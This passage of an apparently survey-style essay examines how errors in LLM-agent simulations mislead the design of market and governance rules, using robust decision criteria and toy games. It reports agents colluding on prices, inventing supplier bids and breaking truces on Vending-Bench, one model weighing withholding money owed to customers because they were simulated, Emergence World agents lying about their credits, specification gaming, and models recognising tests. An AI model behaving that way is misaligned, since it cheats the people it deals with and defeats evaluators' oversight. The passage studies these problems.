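| Posted-bid | 68.0 | 85.8 | 51.1 | 59.8 | 66.2 |
| Bilateral bargaining | 54.4 | 57.1 | 33.2 | 81.0 | 56.4 |

On average the call market wins easily. But Sonnet does best in the continuous double auction, which is Gemini's worst format, and Gemini's second-best format is Sonnet's worst. *Spearman's rank correlation* summarises how well two rankings agree, from 1 for identical orders to −1 for opposite ones:

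ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n(n² − 1))

Sonnet's and Gemini's rankings differ by one place on the call market, four on the double auction, three on bargaining and none on the two posted formats. The squared differences sum to 1 + 16 + 9 = 26, so Spearman's ρ = 1 − 156/120 = −0.3. The rankings plainly do not agree, but five formats are too few to show a real negative relationship.

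Suppose a designer simulates the market with Gemini, but the real traders run on Sonnet. The largest error is 81.0 − 33.2 = 47.8 points, on bargaining, so 2e is 95.6. The biggest gap in Gemini's column is 64.8 points, so the bound can't guarantee the order of any two formats, and six of the ten pairs do reverse. The designer's actual regret is much smaller than the bound. The call market scores highest in Gemini's column, and with Sonnet traders it scores 81.4 − 63.8 = 17.6 points below the best format.

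The opposite mistake leads to a much larger regret. A designer who simulates with Sonnet chooses the double auction, and if the real traders run on Gemini, the regret is 100 − 35.2 = 64.8 points. The error e is the same in both cases because both compare the same two columns.

The rankings of GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 and Sonnet correlate at 0.8 or 0.9 with one another, but Gemini's ranking correlates with theirs at only 0.1, 0 and −0.3. Testing on several models might not have revealed this difference, because someone who tried only the first three would have concluded that the order of the formats was fairly stable.

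The call market has the highest average result across models, probably because agents have the least to decide. They only have to name a price that reflects what the good is worth to them, and the program matches buyers with sellers. In a double auction, they must also judge whether to accept now or wait. However, the call market's results are less predictable than the posted-offer market's, ranging over 36 points between models compared with 20.

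*I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* (Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru, 2026) makes a similar comparison between systems of government. Between 21 and 28 agents played institutions such as a treasury, a parliament or a central bank under one of three templates, labelled "communist", "socialist" and "federal". The labels describe invented systems, not real countries. Another language model read the transcripts and looked for corruption such as bribery, theft or favouritism. The table shows the percentage of runs in which it found at least one case.

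| Model | Communist | Socialist | Federal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 mini | 75 | 30 | 42 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10 | 0 | 60 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100 | 80 | 100 |

The socialist template ranks first for both GPT-5 mini and Sonnet, but the other two swap places. If the socialist template were unavailable, tests with GPT-5 mini would favour the federal one, but Sonnet was corrupt in six runs out of ten under that template and in only one out of ten under the other. Each combination of model and template has only 8 to 12 runs, so either model's ranking could be due to chance. The smaller Qwen model was corrupt in every run, so its results don't rank the templates.

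Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru conclude that the system of government matters more than the choice of model, but only for models that don't fail almost everywhere. Under the socialist template, replacing Sonnet with the larger Qwen model raised the figure from 0 to 80 per cent, a larger increase than any change of template produced for any model in the table.

### Accurate agents and inaccurate populations

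A natural remedy is to make each simulated agent more accurate. *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies* (Itkin, 2026) tested whether this also makes the population more accurate. Itkin used 9,455 published runs in which 32 language-model agents, linked in a network, agreed or disagreed with a statement over eight rounds. He fitted simple formulas that predict each agent's next opinion and could replace the language model in a simulation that needs less computation.

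He scored each formula in two ways. The one-step test supplies the real opinions in one round and measures how well the formula predicts the next. The group test gives it only the starting opinions, lets it generate all eight rounds, and compares the average opinion with the real one on a scale from −1 to 1. In one set of runs with a Llama model, the two tests ranked the formulas in opposite orders:

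| What the formula uses | One-step error (log loss) | Error in the group's average opinion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent's own opinions | 0.224 | 0.171 |
| Also the population's average opinion | 0.183 | 0.421 |
| Also the neighbours' opinions | 0.145 | 0.531 |

The formula that ignored the other agents was worst at predicting individuals and best at predicting the group. One explanation is feedback. In the group test, a formula works from its own earlier predictions, so a slight lean towards agreement in one round can influence every agent in the next. A formula that ignores the other agents can't amplify its mistakes this way.

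Itkin chose this case because the reversal was so clear, and it isn't typical. Compared with using only the population's average, adding the neighbours' opinions improved the one-step predictions in all 16 settings and the group forecasts in 14, though only six of the group improvements were statistically clear. Adding past opinions improved the one-step predictions in 15 settings but did not clearly improve the group forecasts. Better one-step predictions therefore suggest that the group forecasts may also be better, but the group forecasts still need to be checked directly.

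How accurate would the agents have to be to guarantee a good group forecast? Itkin gives a standard inequality that connects the two. For a welfare function that runs from 0 to 1, the error in expected welfare satisfies

e ≤ √(D/2)

D adds up, over all agents and rounds, the part of the log loss that a perfect model would avoid. If real agents move together in ways that the simulated ones don't, D also includes a term for that. With 32 agents and eight rounds, D covers 256 predictions. To guarantee that e is at most 0.05, D must be at most 0.005, or about 0.00002 per prediction. For an agent that is equally likely to agree or disagree, the simulator's probability would have to be within about 0.3 percentage points of the true one in every round. An e of 0.05 still allows a regret of 0.1.

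No language-model simulation is likely to meet that standard. The standard assumes the worst case, and individual errors often cancel, but a designer can only find out whether they do by comparing whole populations.

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) reports that larger models came closer to human behaviour on one outcome and moved further from it on another. The direction of the effect of size sometimes differed even between model families from the same laboratory. The designer therefore cannot simply use the largest model available, and a model that suits a simulation of bargaining may not suit one of voting.

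### Who takes part, and how they meet

Even if a simulator copies each agent perfectly, the designer must still decide how many of each to include. A few unusual agents can change the outcome. In one run described in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies*, 24 agents had settled on a shared word. Six of them then switched to a different word and kept using it no matter what the others did, and eventually the whole population adopted it. A simulator without those six would have predicted that the old convention would last. Mixing models can also help, as in the markets where sellers running on different models colluded less than sellers all running on the same model.

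Some rules depend more than others on who meets whom. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared four ways of getting agents to cooperate, using six language models and four games, including the prisoner's dilemma and a three-player pool game. Without any such arrangement, the models consistently defected. The four arrangements were:

- repetition, where the same players meet again and remember what happened
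- reputation, where players meet new partners but can see their records
- mediation, where players can let a third party choose for them, following a plan that everyone knows in advance
- contracts, where players agree on payments that depend on what each of them does

In theory, repetition, contracts and mediation each allow selfish, rational players to reach the cooperative outcome. In the experiments, contracts and mediation worked best, and cooperation from repetition fell drastically when partners varied. If a designer's simulator always pairs the same two agents but the real platform keeps rematching them, the simulator will overrate repetition much more than contracts, which can change the ranking of the rules.

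Contracts and mediation also depend on assumptions about interaction, though. The simulator carries out every payment, and the mediator always follows its published plan. If a real platform couldn't guarantee both, the simulator would have overrated the two arrangements that ranked highest.

With language-model agents, the wording of a rule is another such detail. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) points out that testing a rule in one wording measures only the effect of that wording on that model, and that repeating the run doesn't separate the effect of the rule from the effect of its wording. It recommends testing each rule in many wordings and on several models, and comparing every run with an otherwise identical run without the rule. Testing ten wordings of each candidate would have raised the cost of the constitution search from $50–$100 to $500–$1,000.

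Extra runs with other wordings and models are worthwhile if the agents' owners will paraphrase the rule or use other models. If the designer controls every prompt and will use the exact wording and model from the simulation, the wording is part of the rule, and averaging over other wordings would only obscure the differences between rules.

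## When agents adapt: how their response changes the best rule

A simulator that is accurate when a rule takes effect can become inaccurate as the agents change. They can learn, find loopholes, switch to newer models, or leave.

### Learning and loopholes

Learning during a run is the easiest kind of adaptation to simulate. The simulated agents need the same information as the real ones and enough time to respond, and Brero and colleagues include an equilibrium phase to provide that time. Without it, the simulation will favour rules that perform well only until agents adapt to them. Too much practice can also mislead, because a rule chosen for agents with a million rounds of experience may not suit beginners.

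Simulated agents can use a loophole only if the program allows the actions it requires. In the AI Economist, for example, agents could move income between years but couldn't hide it.

Suppose the agents in the pool game (at m = 1.5) can hide tokens from the planner, losing 0.2 of each token they hide. Under the refunded fine, a hidden token is worth 0.8 to its owner and a contributed one 0.25, so all six agents hide everything and end with 48 tokens between them. Under another rule, the planner gives each agent its own contribution back from the pool and splits only the growth equally. A contributed token is then worth 1 + 0.5/6, or about 1.08, compared with 1 if the agent keeps it and 0.8 if the agent hides it, so agents gain nothing by hiding tokens.

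| Rule | Total if agents can't hide tokens | Total if they can |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No fine | 60 | 60 |
| Refunded fine of 1 per withheld token | 90 | 48 |
| Contributions returned, growth shared | 90 | 90 |

A simulator that doesn't model hiding gives the last two rules the same score, so the designer might choose the fine and end up with less than if there were no rule.

Cheap simulated agents may also miss loopholes that the real ones find. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models exploited flaws in their tasks slightly more often when they reasoned for longer, though the effect varied a lot between models. A designer who limits the simulated agents' reasoning to save money could therefore underestimate how many real agents will get around a rule.

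### New models and new participants

Nobody can simulate a model that doesn't exist yet, and successive models don't change in a steady direction. In Vending-Bench, a test by Andon Labs, a model runs a simulated vending-machine business and tries to make as much money as possible. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.8 formed fewer price cartels than earlier Claude models. Less than two weeks later, Andon Labs published results for Claude Fable 5. NeuronFeed's *Claude Fable 5 shows increased deception and price fixing* reports that Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. If the two models were equally prone to collude, a gap this large would still occur about one time in ten. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) describes how, by August, Claude Opus 5 had set a record on the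 test while inventing supplier bids and breaking truces.

Changes of this size can reverse a choice between rules. Suppose a cartel reduces welfare by 0.2, and a penalty that prevents cartels lowers it by 0.1 in every run because it also burdens honest sellers. At Opus 4.8's rate, cartels reduce welfare by an average of 0.2 × 4/12 ≈ 0.07 per run, which is less than the penalty does, but at Fable 5's rate they reduce it by 0.15, which is more. A designer who tested only Opus 4.8 would have left the penalty out shortly before sellers upgraded to Fable 5 and made it worthwhile.

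A simulator can include entry and exit if the designer knows roughly what agents could earn elsewhere. The two sellers in Brero and colleagues' market can't leave. With prices capped at 1.24, consumer surplus is 0.94 and each seller earns about 0.12 a round. With a cap of 1.53, consumer surplus is 0.67 and each seller earns 0.244. Suppose a rival platform offers each seller 0.235. Both would leave under the lower cap, since even a seller alone in the market would earn only 0.227. Consumer surplus would then fall to zero, so the higher cap would be the better rule.

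If the rival offers only 0.20, one seller leaves and the other stays. Consumer surplus under the lower cap falls to 0.77, which is still the better result. The designer therefore needs a fairly good estimate of what sellers can earn elsewhere. Predicting which newcomers a rule will attract is even harder.

### How far learning agents answer Lucas

Lucas objected to models that hold behaviour fixed while the policy changes. Zheng and colleagues state that the AI Economist "does not suffer from the Lucas critique", because its agents adapt together with the tax. The agents choose new working hours for each tax schedule, rather than using hours fitted to old data.

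The agents adapt, but the researchers wrote their utility function, chose their list of actions and tuned their training method. The critique now applies to those assumptions. Rawat's objection that the simulation leaves out some responses to tax is part of this argument.

A wrong utility function can cause a large error by itself. In the one-step economy, the elasticity of income depends on δ, the exponent in the cost of working. Suppose the designer sets δ to 3, which makes the elasticity 0.5. With G = 0.2 and a = 2, the Saez formula then gives a best tax rate of 44 per cent. If δ is really 1.5, the elasticity is 2 and the best rate is 17 per cent. The planner therefore chooses a rate more than twice as high as it should be, even though the simulated agents respond perfectly to every tax.

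Zheng and colleagues are right that their approach improves on treating behaviour as fixed. A person's dislike of long hours probably stays the same when a tax change alters how long they work, so a designer could estimate that dislike under one tax and reasonably use it to predict behaviour under another. But the claim of complete immunity goes too far, because the estimate may be wrong and people may not learn as the simulated agents do.

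The objection is more serious when the real agents are AI systems. Their goals may come from a prompt, which the owner can rewrite the day after a new rule takes effect. The designer then can't treat those goals as fixed and would have to model how owners choose them.

Karten and colleagues instead let simulated workers vote for a new planner. They say this "mitigates the Lucas critique" because the rule can change along with the economy. Voting helps when conditions change, but Lucas was concerned with predicting how people respond to a given rule. If the simulated workers respond unrealistically, every planner they elect will learn from the same wrong responses.

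*Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) suggests that forecasts which hold behaviour fixed remain useful for small policy changes over short periods, because the public may take a long time to notice a modest change. It cites the economists Leeper, Sims and Zha for this argument, which may apply less to AI agents because they can read a new rule immediately. Some small changes also have large effects. In the pool game at m = 1.5, raising an unrefunded fine from 0.74 to 0.76 tokens moves it past the threshold of 0.75, and all six agents switch from withholding everything to contributing everything.

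### One rule with two stable outcomes

The training method matters even when the utility function is right, because a rule can have more than one equilibrium. Suppose two agents decide whether to share data. Under rule A, each agent's payoff depends on both choices:

| | Other agent shares | Other agent withholds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Agent shares** | 4 | 0 |
| **Agent withholds** | 3 | 2 |

Under rule A, each agent gets 4 if both share, and one that switched to withholding would get only 3. If both withhold, each gets 2, and switching to sharing would leave an agent with 0. Either outcome will therefore last once the agents reach it, so rule A can lead to a total of 8 or 4. Rule B gives each agent 3 whatever happens, for a total of 6.

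An agent does better by sharing only if the other shares more than two-thirds of the time. Reinforcement learners that begin by choosing at random share half the time. At that rate sharing earns 2 on average and withholding earns 2.5, so they learn to withhold and rule A scores 4. Language-model agents might begin by sharing 80 per cent of the time. Sharing then earns 3.2 and withholding 2.8, so they settle on sharing and rule A scores 8. A designer would therefore pick rule B after simulating the reinforcement learners and rule A after simulating the language-model agents. If the real agents are of the other kind, either choice has a regret of 2.

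Averaging over many runs doesn't solve this. If half the runs end with sharing and half with withholding, rule A's average score is 6, a total that no run produced. It is better to change the rule so that the planner guarantees 2.5 to any agent that shares alone. Sharing is then always the best response, and once both agents share, the planner never has to pay.

*Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Competition* (2021) describes a three-agent game in which Q-learning without exploration could settle at any of several equilibria, some of them very unequal. When one agent explored enough, that agent settled on a strategy that split the payoffs almost evenly between the other two. *Computational Performance of Deep Reinforcement Learning to find Nash Equilibria* (2021) suggests that reinforcement learning in effect selects whichever equilibrium is learnable, and notes that repeated runs may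 find different ones. According to *Learning with Episodic Hypothesis Testing in General Games* (2025), it is still poorly understood how a learning program's design affects which equilibrium is selected.

*Equilibrium Selection for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a general method for designing programs that reach the better equilibria in games that last many steps. The method would be useful to a designer who also trains the real agents. In a simulation of other people's agents, it could mislead, because the simulation might show rule A leading to sharing even if the real agents would withhold.

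### Language models in matching markets

Language-model agents don't always find a best response, even when honesty is one. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) studied markets similar to the one that assigns American doctors to hospitals. Five job seekers and five companies each had their own order of preference, and everyone could see all of these preferences. Each seeker submitted a ranking of the companies, honest or not, and a program made the matches. The agents ran on GPT-5.2 or Gemini 2.5 Flash, with 100 trials in each setting.

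Under *deferred acceptance*, every seeker applies to the first company on its list. Each company provisionally keeps the applicant it likes best and rejects the rest. Rejected seekers apply to the next company on their lists, and this repeats until there are no more rejections. No seeker can gain by lying about its preferences. *Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance* removes applications that pushed another seeker out and then failed anyway, and runs the procedure again. This can give seekers better matches, but they can sometimes gain by lying. Under *random serial dictatorship*, seekers choose one at a time in random order, and none can gain by lying.

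| Mechanism | Can lying pay? | Honest rankings, people | Honest rankings, language models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deferred acceptance | No | about 55% | 95% |
| Efficiency-adjusted version | Yes | about 70% | 87% |
| Random serial dictatorship | No | 40–60% | 99–100% |

The results for people come from earlier experiments. For the first two mechanisms, the language models received the same instructions as the people, and the percentages cover the same kinds of market. People were more honest under the efficiency-adjusted version, while language models were more honest under the original. A designer who wanted honest rankings would therefore choose the wrong one of these two mechanisms after testing on the wrong population.

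The models departed from theory under another mechanism, *top trading cycles*, which lets seekers trade their priority at one company for priority at another. Lying never helps a seeker there either, yet Gemini's agents were honest less often than under the efficiency-adjusted version, usually 70 to 90 per cent of the time. GPT's agents were honest more often under top trading cycles. When seekers rank companies honestly, top trading cycles always produces an efficient match, meaning no seeker could do better without another doing worse. But in some of the job-market settings, fewer than half the matches were efficient. GPT's agents lied more when the prompt described a job market than when it described schools or nurseries, although the game was the same.

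Under the efficiency-adjusted version, agents that lied often got a worse match as a result. Hoshino and colleagues suggest that the agents may have misunderstood the complicated rules or reasoned too much about strategy, but the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

In their reasoning, the agents sometimes named a mechanism and its best strategy, although the prompt mentioned neither. The high honesty rates may therefore come partly from textbooks in the training data. Hoshino and colleagues conclude that publishing clear explanations of a rule could help later models respond as its designer intends. No textbook describes a rule that a search has just invented, so agents may understand it less well than these results suggest.

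### Fifteen days in five worlds

Each agent in the matching markets made one decision, whereas *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) ran populations of ten language-model agents for 15 days. The agents lived in a simulated town with more than 40 locations, real New York weather and access to the news, and had to obtain energy to stay alive. Their rules banned theft, violence, arson and deception, and they could pass new rules with 70 per cent of the vote. Four worlds each used a single model, and a fifth mixed all four models. The crime totals for the single-model worlds come from *Researchers Left AI Agents In A Simulation Without Supervision* (Yetman, 2026).

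| Model | Agents alive after 15 days | Crimes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 |
| Mixed | 3 | 237 |

In a test lasting a day or two, the GPT-5-mini world could easily have looked almost as safe as the Claude world. The GPT-5-mini agents committed hardly any crimes, but they also did too little to stay alive, and all ten died within a week. Crime counts would not have been enough to tell the Grok and Gemini worlds apart either. There were 183 crimes in the Grok world, and all its agents died within four days. Crimes in the Gemini world accumulated at a nearly constant rate, which works out at about 182 by the fourth day, but every agent there survived.

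Extrapolating from a short run can also exaggerate a problem. In the mixed world, crime rose quickly and then levelled off. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the agents may have developed some restraint, but seven of the ten died, which also left fewer to commit crimes.

Claude's agents also added 32 articles to their constitution, so by the end they had different rules from the ones the researchers gave them. When agents can amend a rule, the designer has to judge it partly by the amendments it leads to.

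Akkil and colleagues observe that the worlds had clearly diverged within the first week, and hope that early signs can predict later outcomes. The data only weakly support this hope, because two of the five populations had already died out by then. To be informative, a run should last longer than the slowest process that could greatly change welfare, such as running out of energy.

The mixed world suggests that agents' behaviour can depend heavily on who else takes part. Grok's agents committed crimes in 4.6 per cent of their actions when they lived only with one another, and in 0.4 per cent in the mixed world. Claude's agents committed none in their own world and three in 8,168 actions (0.04 per cent) in the mixed world. But the mixed world had only three Grok agents, and the figure for the all-Grok world covers just the four days before it collapsed. Crime rates also varied widely among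 agents running on the same model, from 0.6 to 7.8 per cent for the three Gemini agents in the mixed world.

The crime count also missed some misconduct. In the Claude world, records of the agents' credits confirmed 18 cases of fraud, the most in any world. Typically, an agent that still had credits begged others for more by saying it had none left.

All five worlds started with the same rules, and the published figures come from one run of each. Repeated runs had similar overall outcomes, but we can't tell from this study whether a longer run would change the ranking of rules. Somebody would have to run several rules for 15 days each to find out.

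### When agents recognise a test

Agents may also behave differently because they know the setting is simulated. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Fable 5 considered withholding money it owed customers, "since customers are part of the simulation anyway".

Current models are fairly good at recognising tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models transcripts of tests and of real use, and asked which was which. For a randomly chosen pair of one test and one real transcript, each model had a 76 to 89 per cent chance of rating the test as more test-like, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The newest Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models each did better than their predecessors. In one part of the study, six models also misclassified real conversations as tests about half the time.

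Li and colleagues measured whether models recognise a test when asked, not whether they notice one unprompted or act on it. The evidence on behaviour is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study in which the rate of compliance with requests changed by more than 1 per cent in only 5 of 25 models. In contrast, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes an experiment in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved more when researchers suppressed internal features associated with fake or suspicious content. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found only a weak link between detecting a test and behaving differently during it, though it examined the change in behaviour closely in just one model.

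Many models probably change little, but a designer can't assume this of the particular models in a simulation. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the test.

Agents that behave too well or too badly in a test can lead the designer to reject a useful rule. Suppose the agents in the pool game at m = 1.5 contribute everything because they think someone is judging them. They end with 90 tokens with or without the refunded fine, so the designer may leave the fine out as unnecessary. In real use without the fine, they would keep their tokens and end with 60. Now suppose the agents withhold everything because they decide that simulated fines don't matter. They end with 60 tokens with or without the fine, so the designer again has no reason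 to adopt it. Rules that rely on penalties are especially at risk, because a test can change how willing agents are to misbehave and how seriously they take the punishment.

Designers can remove some of the clues that agents are in a simulation. In *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* (2026), agents looked after the crew of a simulated habitat. The agents noticed that all the equipment read zero at the start, the clock counted from zero and the crew had placeholder names. The researchers then ran the equipment for a simulated day before the agents arrived, and added calendar dates and realistic names. After these changes, the agents stopped describing their surroundings as a simulation in their reports, although this doesn't prove they believed the habitat was real.

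More realistic detail may not stop agents from recognizing a test. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that recognition depended on whether the task was plausible, not on how realistic the scenario was. A market in which six traders start with identical funds and have no reason to trade would presumably look like a test even if its dates and names were convincing.

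## Methods for choosing rules that survive simulator error

A designer who doubts the simulator can build several versions of it, each with a different value for whatever is uncertain, and look for a rule that does well enough in all of them. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) argues against picking one theory for its simplicity when several fit the data, and points out that some uncertainty would remain however large the sample. For example, if all six agents in the pool game kept their tokens before there was any fine, they may be selfish agents that would respond to a fine, or programs that would keep their tokens regardless. More records from before the fine would not show which they are.

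### Average, worst case and regret

Write s for one simulator on the designer's list, p(s) for its probability and W(r, s) for the score of rule r in it. The designer can then choose the rule with

- the best average: the highest sum over s of p(s) × W(r, s)
- the best worst case, or *maximin*: the highest value of min over s of W(r, s)
- the smallest maximum regret, or *minimax regret*: the lowest value of max over s of [best score of any rule in s − W(r, s)]

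In the pool game, let m be either 1.5 or 0.75, with equal probability. The designer can choose no fine, a fine of 1 for each withheld token, or a milder rule that fines an agent 1 for each token its contribution falls below 7. Fines are not refunded. Under the milder rule, each agent contributes exactly 7 tokens because it can keep the other three without a fine.

| Rule | Tokens, m = 1.5 | Tokens, m = 0.75 | Average | Worst case | Maximum regret |
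| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No fine | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 30 |
| Fine below 7 tokens | 81 | 49.5 | 65.25 | 49.5 | 10.5 |
| Fine on every withheld token | 90 | 45 | 67.5 | 45 | 15 |

Each criterion leads to a different rule. If the original simulator, with m = 1.5, was right, choosing by the average gives up nothing, choosing by maximum regret gives up 9 tokens, and choosing by the worst case gives up 30. If m is really 0.75, the same choices give up 15, 10.5 and 0 tokens, respectively.

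The average depends on the probabilities. The full fine has the best average if the chance of m = 1.5 is more than one in three, and having no fine is better if the chance is lower. A designer who can estimate the probabilities reasonably well should probably use the average. The worst case doesn't depend on the probabilities, so choosing by it would rule out both fines even if m = 0.75 had only a one-in-a-thousand chance.

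Minimax regret needs no probabilities either, but it depends on which rules are on the list. For example, the designer could add a rule that would leave the agents with 100 tokens at m = 0.75 and none at m = 1.5. Nobody would adopt this rule, because it does worst on all three criteria. But it raises the best possible score at m = 0.75 to 100, which makes the maximum regret 40 with no fine, 50.5 with the milder fine and 55 with the full one, so the designer would now choose to have no fine.

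Worst-case scores may also come from a world where every rule does badly. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* compares paths for interest rates under uncertainty about the model of the economy. For 98 per cent of the estimates drawn, the largest loss occurred at the same extreme of the allowed range. Much of the loss there was the same for every path, so the differences between paths had little effect on the worst-case scores, whereas regret subtracts this shared loss.

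The same comparison shows that guarding against the wrong model isn't enough if the designer treats the parameter estimates as exact. An interest-rate path chosen that way had an expected worst-case regret of 49.5, no better than the 48.9 for the path rates actually followed. Allowing for error in the estimates as well reduced the regret to 26.5.

Noise in the simulation runs also biases the worst-case score. If a rule has the same true score in ten simulators and each estimate has a standard error of 0.035, the lowest of the ten estimates will be about 0.05 too low on average. The worst-case criterion therefore penalises rules whose scores vary more from run to run. Guarantees about regret also tend to be averages. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026) notes that the usual minimax guarantee describes the average loss over many possible samples, so the loss from an unlucky sample can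 be larger.

### A hundred climate models

The choice between criteria can have large consequences outside toy games. In *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026) assembled 100 models of the climate and the economy from published parts. They found the best path of emissions cuts for each model, then scored every path in every model. The path with the smallest maximum regret reaches net-zero emissions by 2050, nearly thirty years before the path with the best average welfare across the models.

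Minimising regret leads to faster cuts because emitting too much carbon causes far more regret than emitting too little. For errors of about 500 billion tonnes, the average regret from emitting too much was four times as high, and the largest regret was fifteen times as high.

The criterion may not explain the whole thirty-year gap. Rennels and colleagues also looked for the path with the smallest average regret, and it too reaches zero in 2050. If all models have equal weight, average regret should rank paths in the same order as average welfare, because regret subtracts each path's score from the same total. But they chose the low-regret paths from the 100 candidates and calculated the average-welfare path separately. Some of the gap may therefore come from which paths were among the candidates, or from measuring regret on a different scale from welfare.

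### Training against an adversary

Running every rule in every simulator becomes impractical when dozens of settings are uncertain. A designer can instead draw new settings at random during training, which approximates the average criterion. This technique is called *domain randomisation*. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (2026) describes it, along with methods that prepare for the worst case within a bounded set of changes.

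One way to find the worst changes is to train a program to look for them. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, from 2017, treats errors in a simulator as disturbances that an opponent applies, and trains the opponent together with the program that has to withstand them. For rule design, the procedure would be:

1. The adversary changes some settings of the simulator, within limits that the designer fixes.
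2. The agents respond to the current rule in the changed simulator.
3. The planner adjusts the rule to raise welfare, and the adversary adjusts its changes to lower it.

The best rule depends on what the adversary is rewarded for as well as what it can change. When each agent in the pool game must contribute k tokens, the group ends with 60 + 6k(m − 1) tokens. If the adversary can set m anywhere from 0.75 to 1.5 and is rewarded for minimising this total, it will choose 0.75 whenever k is above zero, so the planner does best by requiring no contribution. If the adversary's reward is instead the planner's regret, the planner does best by requiring about 6.7 tokens from each agent.

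In *Robust Policy Design in Agent-Based Simulators using Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Agrawal, Dyer and colleagues (2025) tried several kinds of adversarial training in an agent-based model of an economy with households, firms, a central bank and a government. Policies from ordinary reinforcement learning became noticeably less effective after small changes to the model. Policies from adversarial training withstood both the kinds of change used in training and other kinds.

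The protection against new kinds of change is the more valuable finding, since no designer can list every error. It is also plausible, because a policy that can't rely on the exact value of one setting may gain less from exploiting the exact values of others. But Agrawal and colleagues made all these changes inside a simulator. Although the new kinds were not part of training, the researchers still had to think of them and program them, so the changes would not have included a household response that the model can't represent.

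A planner trained against a single adversary may learn to counter that adversary's behavior and remain weak against others, so training against several is safer.

### Agents that are only roughly rational

Some simulator errors concern what agents want, or how well they pursue it. *ERMAS* (Zhao, Trott and colleagues, 2021) looks for rules that still work when agents fall slightly short of their best response. A later version of the paper includes a small game that shows why this might matter. In each cell, the first number is welfare and the second is the agent's payoff.

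| | Agent chooses L | Agent chooses R |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Rule T** | 100, 100 | 50, 99 |
| **Rule B** | 99, 100 | 99, 99 |

A perfectly rational agent chooses L under either rule, so rule T scores 100 and rule B scores 99. But the agent loses only 1 by choosing R, and under rule T that mistake halves welfare. Welfare is 1 lower under rule B than under rule T if the simulator was right, and 49 higher if the agent makes the mistake.

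In general, ERMAS seeks

chosen rule = argmax over r of [ min over π in E(r, ε) of W(r, π) ]

where π is the agents' behaviour and E(r, ε) contains every behaviour in which no agent could gain more than ε by changing its own actions. Economists call these ε-equilibria. They also cover agents whose payoffs the designer has slightly wrong. If the simulated payoffs are off by at most e, an agent that does its best by its true payoffs is within 2e of the best by the simulated ones, by the same reasoning that limits a designer's regret to 2e.

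In the pool game at m = 1.5, this favours a larger fine. Under an unrefunded fine of 1, withholding a token costs an agent only 0.25, so an agent willing to give up 1 token of income (ε = 1) might withhold 4 tokens. If all six did so, they would pay 24 in fines and end with 54 tokens, fewer than with no fine. With a fine of 1.75, withholding a single token costs the agent 1, and the worst total is 76.5. Both fines give a total of 90 when agents respond perfectly, so the larger fine adds protection here without lowering that total.

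ε has to stay fairly small. Zhao and colleagues point out that the worst case tells you nothing if the agents may want anything whatever, and suggest starting from the error one expects in the payoffs. Once ε reaches 5 tokens in the pool game, no unrefunded fine, however large, has a better worst case than having no fine.

### Making ERMAS computable

No program can check every ε-equilibrium of a complex economy, so Zhao and colleagues train the simulated agents to find harmful ones. In the later version, each agent learns from the reward

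(λ × own payoff − welfare) / (1 + λ)

With a large λ, the agent mostly looks after itself, and with a small one it mostly tries to lower welfare. The training repeats these steps:

1. Copy the agents and briefly train the copies on their own payoffs alone. The improvement estimates how far each agent is from its best response.
2. Raise λ for agents that are more than ε away and lower it for the rest.
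3. Train the original agents on the mixed reward, and let the planner slowly adjust the rule to raise welfare.

The 2021 version also steers agents away from behaviour that a little retraining would greatly improve. Calculating this exactly requires tracing the effect through every retraining step, so the program estimates it from the differences between a few successive steps.

Brief retraining finds only strategies close to the current one. If an agent has a far better strategy elsewhere, the planner is preparing for behaviour less rational than ε allows. The agents may also miss the most harmful behaviour. Zhao and colleagues later proved that a different algorithm finds nearly the worst behaviour in certain games, but they know of no way to run it on the games in their experiments.

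### Results in matrix games and taxation

The first tests used two agents moving around a small grid of payoffs, one controlling the row and the other the column. The game had a single equilibrium, which was bad for the agents and good for the planner. With a small ε, the agents stayed at this equilibrium. As ε grew, they gave up more of their own payoff to reduce the planner's, as intended. No fixed value of λ produced the same range of behaviour.

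In the next test, the planner chose a number that multiplied its payoff but also carried a penalty, and the agents lost Q times whatever the planner gained. An ordinary planner trained with Q = 0 did better than one trained with Q = 0.5 when the real Q was below 0.3, and worse when it was above 0.3. The ERMAS planner did at least as well as the one trained with Q = 0.5. Randomly changing the agents' payoffs gave no meaningful protection. Even this small game has 2,304 payoffs to vary, and a change has no effect until the agents have learned to respond to it.

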